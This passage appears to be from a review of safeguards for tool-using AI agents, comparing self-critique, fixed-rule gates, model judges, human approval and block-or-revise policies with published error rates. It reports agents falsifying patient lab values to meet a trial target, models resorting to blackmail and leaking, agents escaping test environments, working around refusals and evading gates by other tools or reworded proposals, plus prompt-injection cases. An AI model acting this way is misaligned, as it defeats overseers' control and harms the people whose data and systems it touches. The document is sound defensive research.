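Birhan, Rostamzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *COPEX*, tested self-critique against attacks on agents that use tools through the Model Context Protocol. For the critic, they adapted Reflexion. Before each action, the model wrote a reflection on the run so far, and the software added it to the context. They tested four models against six types of attack, including misleading tool descriptions and tools that changed during a run.

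Over four repetitions, the average attack success rate was 84.2% without reflection and 81.7% with it. Most of the improvement came from Claude Sonnet 4.6, whose rate fell from 67.5% to 59.2%. For GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 and Grok 4.3, the change was under two percentage points in either direction and within the variation between runs. One of the six attacks redirects network traffic without leaving any trace in the text the model reads, so reflection could not have caught it. Leaving that attack out doesn't change the results much.

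The attack success rate counts attacks that the model overlooked and attacks that it noticed but went along with, without separating them. Every scenario contained an attack, so the rate of false alarms could not be measured.

A critic helped a lot in the experiment by Tang and colleagues but only a little in the one by Birhan and colleagues, and two differences may explain why. The risks in the first experiment came mostly from ordinary carelessness, whereas the second used attacks designed to mislead. Tang and colleagues also gave their critic a prompt devoted to risk, and when it objected, the agent had to propose something else. In *COPEX*, the reflection was only added to the context, and the model was free to carry on. The results don't show which difference mattered more.

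Changing what the critic reads looks more promising than asking it to reconsider. In another test, Birhan and colleagues had a separate model inspect the user's task, the tool descriptions and the tools' responses, each on its own, before the agent saw them. This cut attack success by about half on the same six attacks and two others. But the researchers counted a blocked task as a failed attack, so the figure doesn't measure how many harmless tasks the inspection would also stop. Developers can also train guard models specifically for this work.

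Leong points out that a model cannot tell from the content of a memory record whether a claim of authority in it is genuine. A critic can treat the claim as unverified and recommend against acting on it, but verifying it requires a separate mechanism, such as the external monitor Leong built to reject unsigned records.

### When the harm is part of the plan

An agent may also take a harmful step because it serves the agent's goal. Saying that the model "intends" to do this can simply mean that its reasoning describes the harm, or the breach of a rule, as a means to an end. This need not imply anything about the model's inner life.

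In one case from Li and colleagues, an agent had to invite at least 50 eligible patients to a clinical trial, but only 30 qualified. The other 25 patients in the database had a lab value of 10.5, above the limit of 10.0. The agent reasoned that these values might be data entry errors, although nothing suggested they were, and overwrote all 25 with lower ones.

A critic that isn't trying to meet the target could easily object to this. Models condemned their own violations at high rates, which suggests that many would object if prompted separately as judges. But if the critique prompt repeats the target and requests improvements to the plan, the critic has the same incentive as the agent and might repeat the excuse about data entry errors. The critic's instructions should therefore leave out the target and state the rules that the agent must not break.

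Good judgement in a separate test also doesn't guarantee good behaviour. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a 2025 experiment in which Lynch and colleagues gave models control of a fictional company's email, then set the models' goals in conflict with the company's plans. In some cases, models from every developer tested resorted to harmful acts such as blackmail or leaking confidential material, even though they scored well on ordinary safety evaluations.

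An agent that is free to disregard critique may ignore even an accurate objection, or reword its proposal until the critic stops objecting. For critique to help, the software must act on the objection or a person must see it. A model that pursued a harmful goal consistently as both agent and critic would also have a reason to approve its own proposals. The experiment by Li and colleagues can't rule this out, since their models broke rules under pressure to meet a target and then mostly condemned the result when asked.

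## Gates that block an action before it runs

An agent may be free to ignore a critic, but it cannot ignore a gate, because the software executes a proposal only when the gate allows it. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, define a gate as a function that takes the proposed call and the current state and returns one of two answers:

g(tool name, arguments, database state) → allow or reject

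In the disk example, the tool is "delete", the argument is the folder "archive_old", and the state could include a catalogue of the company's backups. A gate could refuse to delete any folder that the catalogue lists as the only copy. The gate doesn't take the agent's reasons for the deletion as input, so a confident argument that the folder is obsolete would make no difference.

A model or a person can also decide whether an action runs. They can consider the user's request and the history of the run, but they may judge the same proposed action differently at different times.

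### What a gate has to satisfy

Computer security researchers have worked on this problem for decades. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) described a reference monitor, a mechanism that checks each attempt by a program to use a file or other resource. Every attempt must pass through the monitor, the programs it controls must be unable to alter it, and it must be small enough for people to verify that it works.

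Gates for AI agents often don't meet these requirements, sometimes by design. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a gate for the company's coding agent in which a model approves or refuses actions in place of the user. File edits inside the user's project skip this gate because developers can review them later through version control.

An agent that can edit files may also be able to edit the gate's settings, so auto mode's default rules block changes to the agent's own permissions. A rule that exists only in the prompt is even weaker, because the model can ignore it. In Leong's system, high-risk calls require a permit, a signed token that names what the agent may do. The system prompt states this requirement, but separate software enforces it by checking the permit before executing the call. *KAIJU* (Guerin and Guerin, 2026) also puts its gate outside the model, in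 compiled code.

Developers can verify a rule of a few lines by reading it, but this is impossible for a language model, so those who use one as a gate have to measure its error rates instead.

A gate also needs a default for when it can't reach a decision. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) recommended refusing by default, so that a request goes through only if a rule permits it. The same choice arises when a gate breaks. Reddy and colleagues made their gates fail open. If a gate crashes, the software records the error and executes the call, so a bug in the gate cannot stop legitimate work. Leong's permit check fails closed, so a deletion without a valid permit does not run.

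The choice between failing open and failing closed matters because model judges sometimes return no usable answer. Caldwell and colleagues requested 195,880 decisions for *ScopeJudge*, and 1,398 came back in a form the software could not read. They left these out of the scores, but a live system would have had to either execute or refuse those calls. For a permanent deletion, refusing the call is usually the better choice.

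### Fixed rules

Reddy and colleagues tested fixed rules on simulated customer service for an airline. The airline's policy forbids certain cancellations and changes, but the booking tools do not enforce it. The cancellation tool, for example, may check only that a reservation exists before cancelling it. The agent ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small, older model. In 78% of the failures, the final database was wrong even though no tool had returned an error. The agent could report success, and the operator could not tell from the record of the run that it had broken the policy.

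They then added four gates. The success rate over 250 runs rose from 29.6% to 42.0%, and a repeat with new random seeds and three times as many runs gave almost the same gain (30.8% to 43.1%). The agent also completed 26% of the tasks on all five attempts, up from 8%. Blocking an action can raise the success rate here because a forbidden change spoils the final database, while blocking it leaves the agent a chance to do the task properly.

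The gates varied greatly in quality. Reddy and colleagues counted a refusal as correct if the benchmark's own solution also avoided the action.

| Gate | What it refuses | Refusals | Correct refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancellation | Cancelling a reservation that the policy does not allow customers to cancel | 161 | 161 (100%) |
| Read before write | Changing a record that the agent has not read | 90 | 70 (78%) |
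| Baggage | Removing bags or charging for them in ways the policy forbids | 42 | 2 (5%) |
| Passenger count | Changing the number of passengers | 9 | 9 (100%) |

Almost all of the improvement came from the cancellation gate. The baggage gate mostly blocked changes that the agent should have made. A fixed rule produces the same result for the same inputs, so a badly written one repeats its mistake every time the situation comes up. Developers have to audit each gate separately, because an overall gain can hide a gate that does more harm than good.

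Fixed rules are most useful when someone gives the agent false information. In one task, the user lied to get a cancellation that the policy forbade. Agents with the gates handled this task correctly in all 16 attempts, while agents without them succeeded at most once in 16. The gate checked the reservation in the database, so the lie did not affect the gate's result.

GPT-5.2, a stronger model, still proposed forbidden changes. The gates refused at least one call in 43 of its 250 runs, and its success rate rose from 61.2% to 71.6%. Reddy and colleagues did not repeat this experiment, and given the margin of error, the gain could be anywhere from almost zero to about 21 percentage points.

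The gates did not help on a set of retail tasks, where the tools already reject forbidden changes. The number of successful runs fell from 40 to 37 of 64, largely because a bug in one gate blocked corrected requests that the tool would have accepted. Reddy and colleagues tested the airline gates on only one set of 50 tasks, so it is also uncertain how well those gates would work on new tasks.

### A model as judge

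Many limits on an agent depend on what the user asked for, and no database records that. In the security testing that Caldwell and colleagues studied, for example, each client decides which machines the agent may access. Five professional testers labelled 4,897 proposed calls and found that 7.7% went beyond the client's limits. Eight models then judged the same calls with varying amounts of context.

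Given only a general policy and the proposed call, the median judge caught 0.5% of the violations. With the user's request added, the judges caught between 60% and 94%. More context did not always help, as Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught 81% with the request but only 43% when it also had the agent's earlier calls. The experts disagreed with each other about 11.9% of the calls, so even a very good judge would not match every expert.

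Auto mode in Claude Code is a deployed gate of this kind. A fast filter first allows or flags each action. If it flags the action, the model reasons at length before making the final decision. On its own, the fast filter missed 6.6% of a set of dangerous actions and blocked 8.5% of ordinary ones. With the second stage, false blocks fell to 0.4%, but the miss rate rose to 17%. The miss rate is imprecise because it rests on only 52 actions, all from real sessions.

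*Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* (2026) tested later versions of the gates in Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Its tasks included operations work, such as cancelling jobs and cleaning up files, and tasks with prompt injections. The error rates were much higher.

| Judge | Measured by | Miss rate | False blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, with the user's request | Caldwell and colleagues | 6% | about 12.5% |
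| GLM-5.2, with the request and earlier calls | Caldwell and colleagues | 13% | about 7% |
| Claude Code's auto mode | Anthropic | 17% | 0.4% |
| Claude Code's checker | *Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* | 54% | 37% |
| Codex's checker | *Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* | 93% | 10% |

These figures show that a judge's error rate depends heavily on the cases it is given, so a published rate may not hold for a developer's own agent. They can't be used to rank the products, because the tests differ in difficulty and the Claude Code checker's miss rate in the later study is based on only 24 actions.

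False blocks matter more than their rate suggests, because dangerous proposals are rare. If a share *b* of proposals is dangerous, the judge misses a share *m* of those, and it refuses a share *f* of the acceptable ones, then:

share of refusals that are correct = *b*(1 − *m*) / (*b*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *b*)*f*)

If one in 1,000 proposed actions were dangerous, more than 99% of refusals would be mistaken at the error rates the table gives for Claude Opus 4.8, compared with about five in six at the rates Anthropic published for auto mode. This helps explain why a company might accept a higher miss rate to reduce false blocks.

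In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the judge identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as authorised by the user. For example, if a user asks the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), the judge might treat this as permission to overwrite the project's shared history. Similarly, if a user asks the agent to "free some space", the judge could identify deleting "archive_old" as irreversible and still treat it as authorised.

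The judge's inputs also affect how easily it can be misled. Auto mode withholds the agent's explanations and the tools' output from the judge, so neither those explanations nor text an attacker plants in the output can sway it. But the judge also loses evidence. If the agent proposes cancelling a job that the user never named, the judge cannot tell whether the agent looked up the job's identifier or made it up.

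### A person who approves each action

A person can ask a colleague about "archive_old" or remember that it holds the backups, but people often approve the agent's proposals without examining them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts, though that alone does not show carelessness, because most prompts concern harmless commands.

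The same announcement describes an experiment that gives stronger evidence. A research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This decline is consistent with approval fatigue, in which people stop reading prompts because there are so many. The low starting rate suggests that many testers weren't reading the prompts closely to begin with.

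Auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic had a stake in this result because it was about to make auto mode the default. The testers also worked in a test environment with none of their own files at risk, so they may have been less careful than they would be at work.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that user review was a factor in 105. In 80 of those, the user had allowed actions to run without an approval prompt. In 31, the prompt showed a command but didn't make clear how it would affect the files.

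People sometimes approve actions that exceed the task even when prompts describe them clearly. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people without a software background supervise a simulated assistant for a day of errands. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond the assigned task, and the prompts described every action in plain language. Participants who reviewed each action individually allowed 40% of the excessive ones. For example, 12 of 34 people approved the permanent deletion of an old work timesheet.

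Another group first wrote standing rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. For each rule they could choose "allow", "ask" or "never", and chose "ask" for 114 of 140. When the assistant then asked, they approved 67% of the excessive actions. Setting the rules in advance mostly postponed the decision, and this group blocked fewer excessive actions overall than the people who reviewed each action individually.

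Some of these approvals may have been sensible. Most participants let the assistant call the airport and confirm a flight, which nobody had asked it to do but many travellers would welcome. Yan's figures therefore measure how often people let an agent exceed its task, whether or not the action was harmful.

Human approval probably works better when the prompts are few and important. Claude Code users reject 39% of the agent's plans but only 3% of its requests for individual permissions. Plans may contain more mistakes, but reviewing a plan is also less repetitive than approving commands. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests showing in the prompt whether an action can be undone. A gate could then let the agent list folders freely and require approval for permanent deletions. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems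 themselves.

### Permitted actions that do harm

Even a gate that always enforces its rule correctly can allow harm. Leong tested this with GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in a sandbox, an isolated environment with real files but no real users. The gate checked each record before adding it to the model's context and rejected any that were forged, altered, reused or unsigned. It then required a permit for deletions, which covered only one temporary folder.

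In 1,350 trials, no file outside the permitted folder was deleted. In 750 of them, the gate rejected a bad record before the model received anything. In the other 600, the models tried 83 times to delete something outside a permit's scope, and the gate refused every attempt. In 34 of those attempts, the path appeared to lie inside the folder but led outside it. A check that only compared the text of the path would have allowed all 34.

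Leong also tested what happens when a trusted source passes on an attacker's text. The source signed the record as usual, the agent held a valid permit, and the record contained an instruction to delete files inside the permitted folder. The agent deleted them in 31 of 42 trials. In computer security, this is called a confused deputy, a program that someone else tricks into using its legitimate permission on their behalf.

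The gate worked as designed in all of these trials. Its rule checked who had signed the record and which folder the permit named, but not whether the user wanted those files deleted. Suppose the same call arrives twice in the same state, once because the user wants the files deleted and once because an attacker does. A gate that considers only the call and the state must treat both the same way, so it is wrong on one of them.

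A narrower permit would limit the damage. If the user approved deleting only three named installation files, an attacker could not use the permit to delete the backup. But someone has to know in advance which files to delete, and users often delegate a cleanup to an agent because they don't know.

The sandbox results also provide little evidence of how well the gate would withstand a determined attacker. Leong describes them as a test of whether the checks work correctly, and notes that a stolen permit or signing key would defeat those checks.

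### Rules that nobody wrote

A fixed rule covers only what its author anticipated. Participants in *Let the Agent Do It?* described agents that stayed inside the folders they had permission to use but did more there than expected. If a gate refuses every action that no rule allows, a forgotten rule blocks a safe action instead of letting a dangerous one through, which is usually the less harmful error. Refusing by default also interrupts users more often, and they respond by loosening the rules. By June 2026, about half of Claude Code's active command-line users had written a rule that lets certain commands run without an approval prompt. Many of these rules allow any program in a language such as Python, which is nearly the same as allowing everything.

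Some limits are also hard to write as rules. Reddy and colleagues stress that their method works only if software can tell from the call and the current state whether the call breaks the rule. Software can check "Never delete the last copy" if the backup catalogue is complete, but a model or a person has to judge "Don't delete anything the finance team might still need."

Software has to match each rule to the right tools. Yan built a prototype in which a model read each tool's description and labelled what the tool could do, so that a rule such as "never delete" would apply to every tool that deletes things. In a simulation, these rules failed to block 14% of the tools they should have blocked and blocked 4% of the tools they should have allowed.

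### Dangers that the call does not show

Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Shall We Approve?* that a command's text may not reveal what it does. The command `make clean` normally deletes temporary build files, but a file in the project defines what "clean" means, so the same command could instead delete the source code and its history. A gate that reads only the command receives the same input in both cases.

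Wu and colleagues built 102 tasks in which an ordinary command ran a tool that secretly deleted or overwrote a protected file. They paired each task with a safe version that had the same request and command but a harmless tool. Six existing systems allowed harm in 35.3% to 94.1% of the dangerous tasks. A stricter judge, a model that had the whole dialogue but no evidence of the command's effects, reduced harm to 17.6% but also blocked 61.8% of the safe versions.

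Their own gate, Caper, runs the command before deciding on it:

1. The software saves a snapshot of the workspace.
2. It runs the command there without network access and records what changes.
3. A separate model receives the user's task and a short report of the effects.
4. If the model approves, the software keeps the result. Otherwise it restores the snapshot and tells the agent why.

With Caper, harm occurred in 7.8% of the dangerous tasks, and the gate blocked 1.0% of the safe twins. In one test, a command for updating a database also deleted three of its tables. The report showed that the database had shrunk from 32 to 20 kilobytes, and the judge blocked the command.

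Observing the effects was more useful than having the model predict them. Predictions reduced harm further, to 3.9%, but the judge still blocked 61.8% of the safe twins because it remained uncertain about what the tools would do.

Caper can only roll back changes inside its container, so it could not undo a sent email. Programs can behave differently in a sandbox. Wu and colleagues also did not test attackers who adapt to the gate. In the disk example, the report would list every file removed from "archive_old", but it would not show that no other copy exists, and the judge would need the backup catalogue to find that out.

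### Actions that take another route

A gate on the deletion tool does not stop deletions made by other means. In Leong's sandbox, Gemini 2.5 Pro made three calls to a code-execution tool that the gate did not cover. The calls had no effect because the sandbox returned a dummy result, but in a real system such a tool might have been able to delete files. Similarly, according to Wu and colleagues, the automatic reviewer in Codex by default checks only requests that reach outside the workspace, so it would not examine a deletion inside the workspace.

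*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) notes that the action that runs may also differ from the one a person approved. For instance, a person might approve a command that starts a script, and another process might change the script before it runs.

An agent can get around a gate without being malicious. *Let the Agent Do It?* observes that agents are designed to look for another way when a user denies a request. If a gate refuses to delete "archive_old", the agent might move the folder to a location that a scheduled job empties every night. Each step could be permissible on its own, so a gate that checks one call at a time might allow the whole sequence. The most reliable remedy is to restrict the permissions of the agent's account. An account with read-only access to the backups cannot delete them with any tool.

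## After a block: end the run or let the agent revise

When a gate blocks a proposed action, the software can end the run, or tell the agent about the block and let it propose something else. If a gate blocks the deletion of "archive_old" and the run ends, the backup survives, but the disk is still full and a person has to finish the job. If the run continues, the agent may find a safe way to free space or another way to destroy the backup.

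Some companies end the run. *LlamaFirewall* (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis et al., 2025) describes a set of open-source guards that Meta uses in production. One detects attempts to override a model's instructions, another audits the agent's reasoning for signs of prompt injection, and a third scans the code it writes for security flaws. When the first two detect a problem, the software aborts the run. Anthropic introduced a similar response for security tests after Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems (*Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026). If a model tries to escape its test environment, a classifier blocks the call before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

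### The same guard with both responses

In *ToolSafe*, Mou, Xue and colleagues (2026) compared the two responses using the same guard model, TS-Guard, which they had trained for the purpose. TS-Guard reads the user's request, the run so far and the proposed call. It writes a short analysis, judges whether the request is malicious and whether an attacker's instructions led to the call, and then rates the call's harmfulness.

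The run-ending version, which follows LlamaFirewall, stops the agent as soon as it detects a problem. The other version withholds the flagged call and adds the guard's full output to the agent's context, with a suggestion to try a safer tool. The agent then continues, and the guard checks every later call.

The main test was AgentDojo, a set of simulated banking, travel and office tasks in which some of the data the agent reads contains planted instructions. The agent ran on GPT-4o.

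| Response to a flagged call | Attacks that succeeded | User tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| No guard | 56.2% | 26.9% |
| End the run | 0.95% | 20.8% |
| Return feedback and continue | 1.16% | 42.8% |

Feedback let through about two more attacks per thousand than ending the run, but the agent completed twice as many tasks. It also completed more tasks than with no guard, because a successful attack often keeps the agent from finishing the user's task. In one example, a user asked how many appointments they had on a certain day, and a calendar entry contained an instruction to send an email. Without a guard, the agent sent the email, reported that it had done so and never answered the question.

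The comparison is imperfect because the run-ending version also had an input filter, the first of LlamaFirewall's guards. The filter may have ended some runs before the agent proposed anything harmful, which would make ending the run look worse than it is. It may also have stopped some attacks that TS-Guard would have missed.

The advantage of feedback also varied a lot. With the smaller model Qwen2.5-14B, the agent completed 42.7% of the AgentDojo tasks with feedback, 36.5% when a block ended the run, and 42.6% without a guard. Here, feedback only kept the completion rate about the same as it was without a guard.

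On a second benchmark, Agent Security Bench, the result depended on where the attack appeared. When the attacker's text was part of the user's request, GPT-4o completed 18.9% of tasks with feedback and 2.8% with the run-ending version. When the text was in a tool's output, the figures were 49.0% and 46.6%. The agent saw that output only after it had called a tool for the user's task, so ending the run probably left less of the task unfinished.

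If the user's request is itself harmful, there is no useful work to save. Mou and colleagues tested this case with AgentHarm, a collection of harmful requests. GPT-4o refused 96.6% of them when a block ended the run, 94.3% when the agent received feedback instead, and 62.5% without a guard.

Feedback moderately increased the amount of computing needed. On AgentDojo, the guard returned feedback to the GPT-4o agent about once per task, and the agent had to process 36% more text. The average number of steps fell from 6.4 to 3.8, which Mou and colleagues attribute to the agent spending less time on the attackers' goals.

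### Weaker guards and poorer feedback

If the guard misses a dangerous call, the agent gets no feedback and has no reason to revise the call. Mou and colleagues showed how much this matters by putting two other guard models, ShieldAgent and Safiron, into the feedback version. The table combines the AgentDojo results with each guard's error rates on 1,220 recorded calls from the same benchmark. The false block rates are calculated from the accuracy and detection rates in the paper.

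| Guard | Miss rate | False blocks | Attacks that succeeded | User tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TS-Guard | 10.5% | 7% | 1.2% | 42.8% |
| ShieldAgent | 2.8% | 54% | 1.4% | 24.9% |
| Safiron | 43.8% | 23% | 7.7% | 22.4% |

ShieldAgent missed very few unsafe calls, but it flagged more than half of the acceptable ones. With ShieldAgent, the agent completed fewer tasks than with no guard, even though it could revise after every block. Safiron did badly on both counts. On Agent Security Bench, it missed two thirds of the unsafe calls, and 65.5% of the attacks planted in tool outputs succeeded despite the feedback, compared with 80% without a guard.

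The content of the feedback also affects how often attacks succeed. In another test on the same benchmark, Qwen2.5-14B received either TS-Guard's full output or only its harmfulness rating. The detector was the same, but attacks succeeded in 7.0% of cases with the full output and 26.0% with only the rating. One plausible reason is that the agent couldn't tell from a number what was wrong with its call, so it proposed further versions of the attack, any of which the guard could miss.

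Even a successful revision can retain content from the attack. Mou and colleagues describe a case in which a user asked an agent to update the treatment plan of a patient with a chronic illness. A medical database returned a planted request to share a named patient's cancer diagnosis. The agent proposed doing so, the guard returned feedback that this departed from the user's task, and the agent switched to a tool for reviewing prescriptions. This prevented the leak, but the new call contained the patient number from the planted text, which belonged to a patient the user had never mentioned.

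The tool's reply then repeated the attacker's request. The agent ignored it this time, but an agent that continues after an attack still has the attacker's text in its context and may encounter more of it.

### A limited number of revisions

An agent that may revise without limit could keep proposing variations forever. Developers can prevent this with a revision budget, the maximum number of times a gate sends a proposal back. They must also decide what happens when the budget runs out.

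*Think Before You Act* (2026) tests a gate called JevAct that has such a budget. Each step of the agent's run has four stages:

1. **Propose:** The agent's model writes a message, a tool call or both.
2. **Trigger:** The software selects a check if the proposal would change a record or setting, or if the agent is about to give up and hand the user over to a person. Other proposals go ahead unchecked.
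3. **Check:** For a change, program code looks for rule violations in the records, and a separate model answers yes-or-no questions about the conversation, such as whether the user asked for a cancellation. For a hand-off, the model checks whether the agent has skipped any required troubleshooting steps.
4. **Commit or revise:** If the proposal passes, the software executes it. If not, the software discards it and the agent tries again with the feedback in its context.

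The agent is allowed two revisions for a change and one for a hand-off. Once it has used them up, the software commits the next proposal without checking it. After refusing a change for the second time, the software tells the agent to reply to the user instead of calling the tool, but nothing enforces this. If the agent proposed the same cancellation three times, the software would commit it, even if the code had twice established from the records that the policy forbids it.

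This rule prevents a faulty check from trapping the agent in a loop, but it also makes JevAct fail open when the budget runs out. JevAct also fails open when the checking code has an error, which it counts as finding no violation. Failing open is reasonable for a hand-off, where the worst outcome is usually that a person takes over too early, but not for a permanent deletion.

The results were mixed. On simulated telephone support, the share of tasks solved in all three attempts rose for all eight agents, by an average of 16.9 percentage points. For Claude Opus 4.6, it rose from 39.5% to 80.7%. But the gain disappeared when a different model played the customer. On airline customer service, four of six agents improved on the same measure and two got worse. On a third benchmark, which has no written policy, all nine agents became more consistent, but for five of them the number of tasks solved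 at least once fell.

Part of the benefit may come simply from making the agent reconsider. For gpt-oss-120b, sending every change back once without checking it worked as well as the full airline gate, so the content of the verdict apparently did not matter. It did matter for GPT-4.1, which did no better with these automatic rejections than with no gate, while the full gate raised its success rate from 50% to 72% in a single trial.

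These figures measure completed tasks, so they don't show how often a forbidden action went through because the budget had run out. It can't have happened often on the airline tasks. The gate sent back at most 0.39 proposals per run on average, and it has to send a change back twice before the next one goes unchecked, so there were fewer than 0.2 unchecked proposals per run on average.

### Ending the run at the first block

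In *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested a guard with the opposite design. They studied agents with access to "skills", which are reusable written instructions for common tasks, and found that harmless skills made agents more likely to act on harmful requests. To counter this, they had a language model check each proposed call. If the checker blocks a call, the run ends and the agent cannot plan again. The software also treats it as a block if the checker crashes, takes too long or returns an unusable answer.

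The table shows the effect on a Qwen3-30B agent with skills. The unsafe actions come from runs with harmful requests, and the completed tasks come from runs with harmless ones.

| Benchmark | Unsafe runs, no guard | Unsafe runs, with guard | Harmless tasks completed, no guard | Harmless tasks completed, with guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeAgentBench (household tasks) | 86.7% | 44.0% | 70.3% | 67.6% |
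| AgentHarm (online services and other tools) | 30.7% | 6.9% | 79.0% | 71.9% |
| LPS-Bench (computer use) | 66.2% | 20.0% | 60.0% | 52.3% |

Ending the run did not make up for the checker's misses. On the household tasks, the agent still did something unsafe in 44% of the runs with harmful requests. Stopping was much better at preventing the agent from completing the harmful task, since a guard that misses the first harmful step can still catch the second and prevent the third. On LPS-Bench, the agent carried out an unsafe action in 20.0% of the runs with harmful requests but achieved the harmful goal in only 3.1%, down from 55.4% without the guard.

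The guard reduced the share of harmless tasks the agent completed by 2.7 to 7.7 percentage points. Zhang and colleagues did not test a version with feedback, so it is unclear how many more of these tasks the agent could have completed if allowed to revise.

If every block ends the run, longer harmless runs are less likely to finish, because a single false block is enough to stop them. If a gate wrongly refuses 0.4% of acceptable calls, the rate Anthropic published for auto mode, and these errors are independent, a harmless run of 100 calls has a 67% chance of finishing. If the gate wrongly refuses 7% of acceptable calls, as TS-Guard did on AgentDojo, fewer than half of harmless 10-call runs would finish. An agent that receives feedback instead can often recover from a false block by explaining itself, asking the user or using another tool.

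### How retries add risk

Feedback gives the agent another chance to do the job safely, but it also gives a dangerous proposal another chance to get past the gate. A small calculation shows how large this effect can be. Suppose that:

- the agent's first proposal is dangerous,
- the gate misses any dangerous proposal with probability *m* = 10%,
- each revision is still dangerous with probability *r* = 50%, and
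- the agent may revise twice.

If the run ends at the first block, a dangerous action gets through only when the gate fails to block the first proposal, which happens in 10% of cases.

If the agent may revise and the gate checks every revision, there are two further ways for the danger to get through. The gate may catch the first proposal (90%), receive a dangerous revision (50%) and miss it (10%), which adds 4.5 points. Or it may catch both of these, receive a second dangerous revision and miss that one, which adds about 2 points:

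*m* + (1 − *m*)*r* × *m* + ((1 − *m*)*r*)² × *m* = 10% + 4.5% + 2.0% = 16.5%

If the software commits the last revision without a check, as JevAct does, the final *m* disappears from the formula, because a dangerous second revision always gets through:

*m* + (1 − *m*)*r* × *m* + ((1 − *m*)*r*)² = 10% + 4.5% + 20.3% = 34.8%

Letting the agent revise therefore raises the risk by about two thirds compared with ending the run if every revision is checked, and more than triples it if the last revision is left unchecked.

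By the same calculation, if the gate never refuses an acceptable proposal, an agent allowed two revisions reaches a safe alternative in 65% of cases, compared with none when the run ends at the first block. Per 100 cases, 65 finished jobs may well be worth 6.5 additional accidents if someone can repair the mistakes, but probably not if an accident could destroy the only copy of a company's records.

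Leaving the last revision unchecked turns the 18% of cases that would have ended in a refusal into dangerous actions. It adds no safe alternatives, since a check would have let those through anyway. The rule can help only when the gate repeatedly refuses acceptable proposals.

The size of the budget has opposite effects under the two rules:

| Revisions allowed | Danger gets through if the gate checks every revision | Danger gets through if the last revision is unchecked |
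|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14.5% | 55.0% |
| 2 | 16.5% | 34.8% |
| 3 | 17.4% | 25.6% |
| No limit | 18.2% | 18.2% |

Each additional revision adds a little risk, even when the gate checks every proposal. But if the gate doesn't check the last revision, allowing only a few revisions is the most dangerous setting, because the agent reaches the unchecked proposal sooner.

Mou and colleagues compared the two responses with TS-Guard on two agents and three sets of attacks. In all six comparisons, more attacks succeeded with feedback than when the run ended, by 0.2 to 1.5 percentage points. The difference is in the same direction as in the calculation, though the input filter in the run-ending version may account for some of it.

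### When the attempts are not independent

The calculation assumes that attempts are independent. Whatever happened before, the gate has a 10% chance of missing each dangerous proposal, and each revision has a 50% chance of being dangerous. With real agents and gates, these chances can rise or fall from one attempt to the next.

Retries add less risk when the gate is consistent, as a fixed rule is. If the agent only repeats a blocked action, the gate blocks it again, so the risk stays at 10% as long as the gate checks every revision.

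A gate that judges consistently also misses the same kinds of mistakes consistently. In a test on 260 airline calls, 101 were wrong, and 42 of those failed none of the questions in JevAct's gate. The questions came from the airline's policy, but these 42 calls were wrong because they didn't match the user's request. The gate would miss such a call on the first attempt, so the software's response to a block would make no difference. An average miss rate hides the fact that the rate is close to 100% for some dangers and close to zero for others.

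Retries add much more risk when the agent adapts to the refusals. Suppose the gate misses 10% of dangerous first proposals but 50% of dangerous revisions, because the agent rewords them until they look harmless. Then a dangerous action gets through in 38% of cases even though the gate checks every revision, compared with 34.8% under the unchecked rule above. An agent can do this without malice, because agents tend to look for another way after a refusal. According to Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), Claude models often worked around a restriction instead of stopping.

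Detailed feedback could make this better or worse. In the tests with TS-Guard, a full explanation made attacks less likely to succeed, presumably because the agent had been misled and the explanation brought it back to the user's task. An agent intent on a forbidden action could use the same explanation to work out what the guard checks for. Training could also reinforce such behaviour. When Anthropic added a classifier like the one in its security tests to some training environments, it modified the classifier to avoid giving models an incentive to evade it.

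Planted instructions can cause a different kind of dependence. While the attacker's text remains in the context, a second proposal may be dangerous for the same reason as the first. If so, *r* stays high for every revision, and a larger budget mostly produces more attempts at the same attack.

Developers can reduce these risks without giving up revision. They can give the gate a record of the proposals it has already refused, so that it can recognise a reworded version. The gate can also check the last revision like any other, and if it refuses that one too, the software can end the run and pass the task to a person. In the full-disk example, the agent would get two chances to find something else to delete. If it still tried to remove "archive_old", an administrator would have to decide.

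## What halting can enforce and what needs editing

Ending a run prevents the agent's next action but doesn't undo or complete what the agent has already done. Stopping can keep an agent from deleting a backup, but if the agent has just taken a database offline and was about to bring it back, stopping leaves the database offline. Computer security researchers have worked out which rules a monitor can enforce by halting a program and which rules require it to change what the program does. Their results apply to programs in general, including AI agents.

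### Safety and liveness

The theory treats a run as a sequence of actions a₁, a₂, …, aₙ, called an execution. A monitor is a program that receives each action before it takes effect. A property is a rule that classifies each execution, taken on its own, as acceptable or unacceptable.

A safety property is a rule that stays broken once a sequence of actions breaks it, no matter which actions follow. "Never delete the last copy of the company's records" is a safety property because nothing the agent does later changes the fact that it deleted that copy.

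A liveness property is a rule that can still be satisfied after any finite sequence of actions. "Whoever takes the database offline must bring it back" is an example, because the agent can still restore the database however long it has been down.

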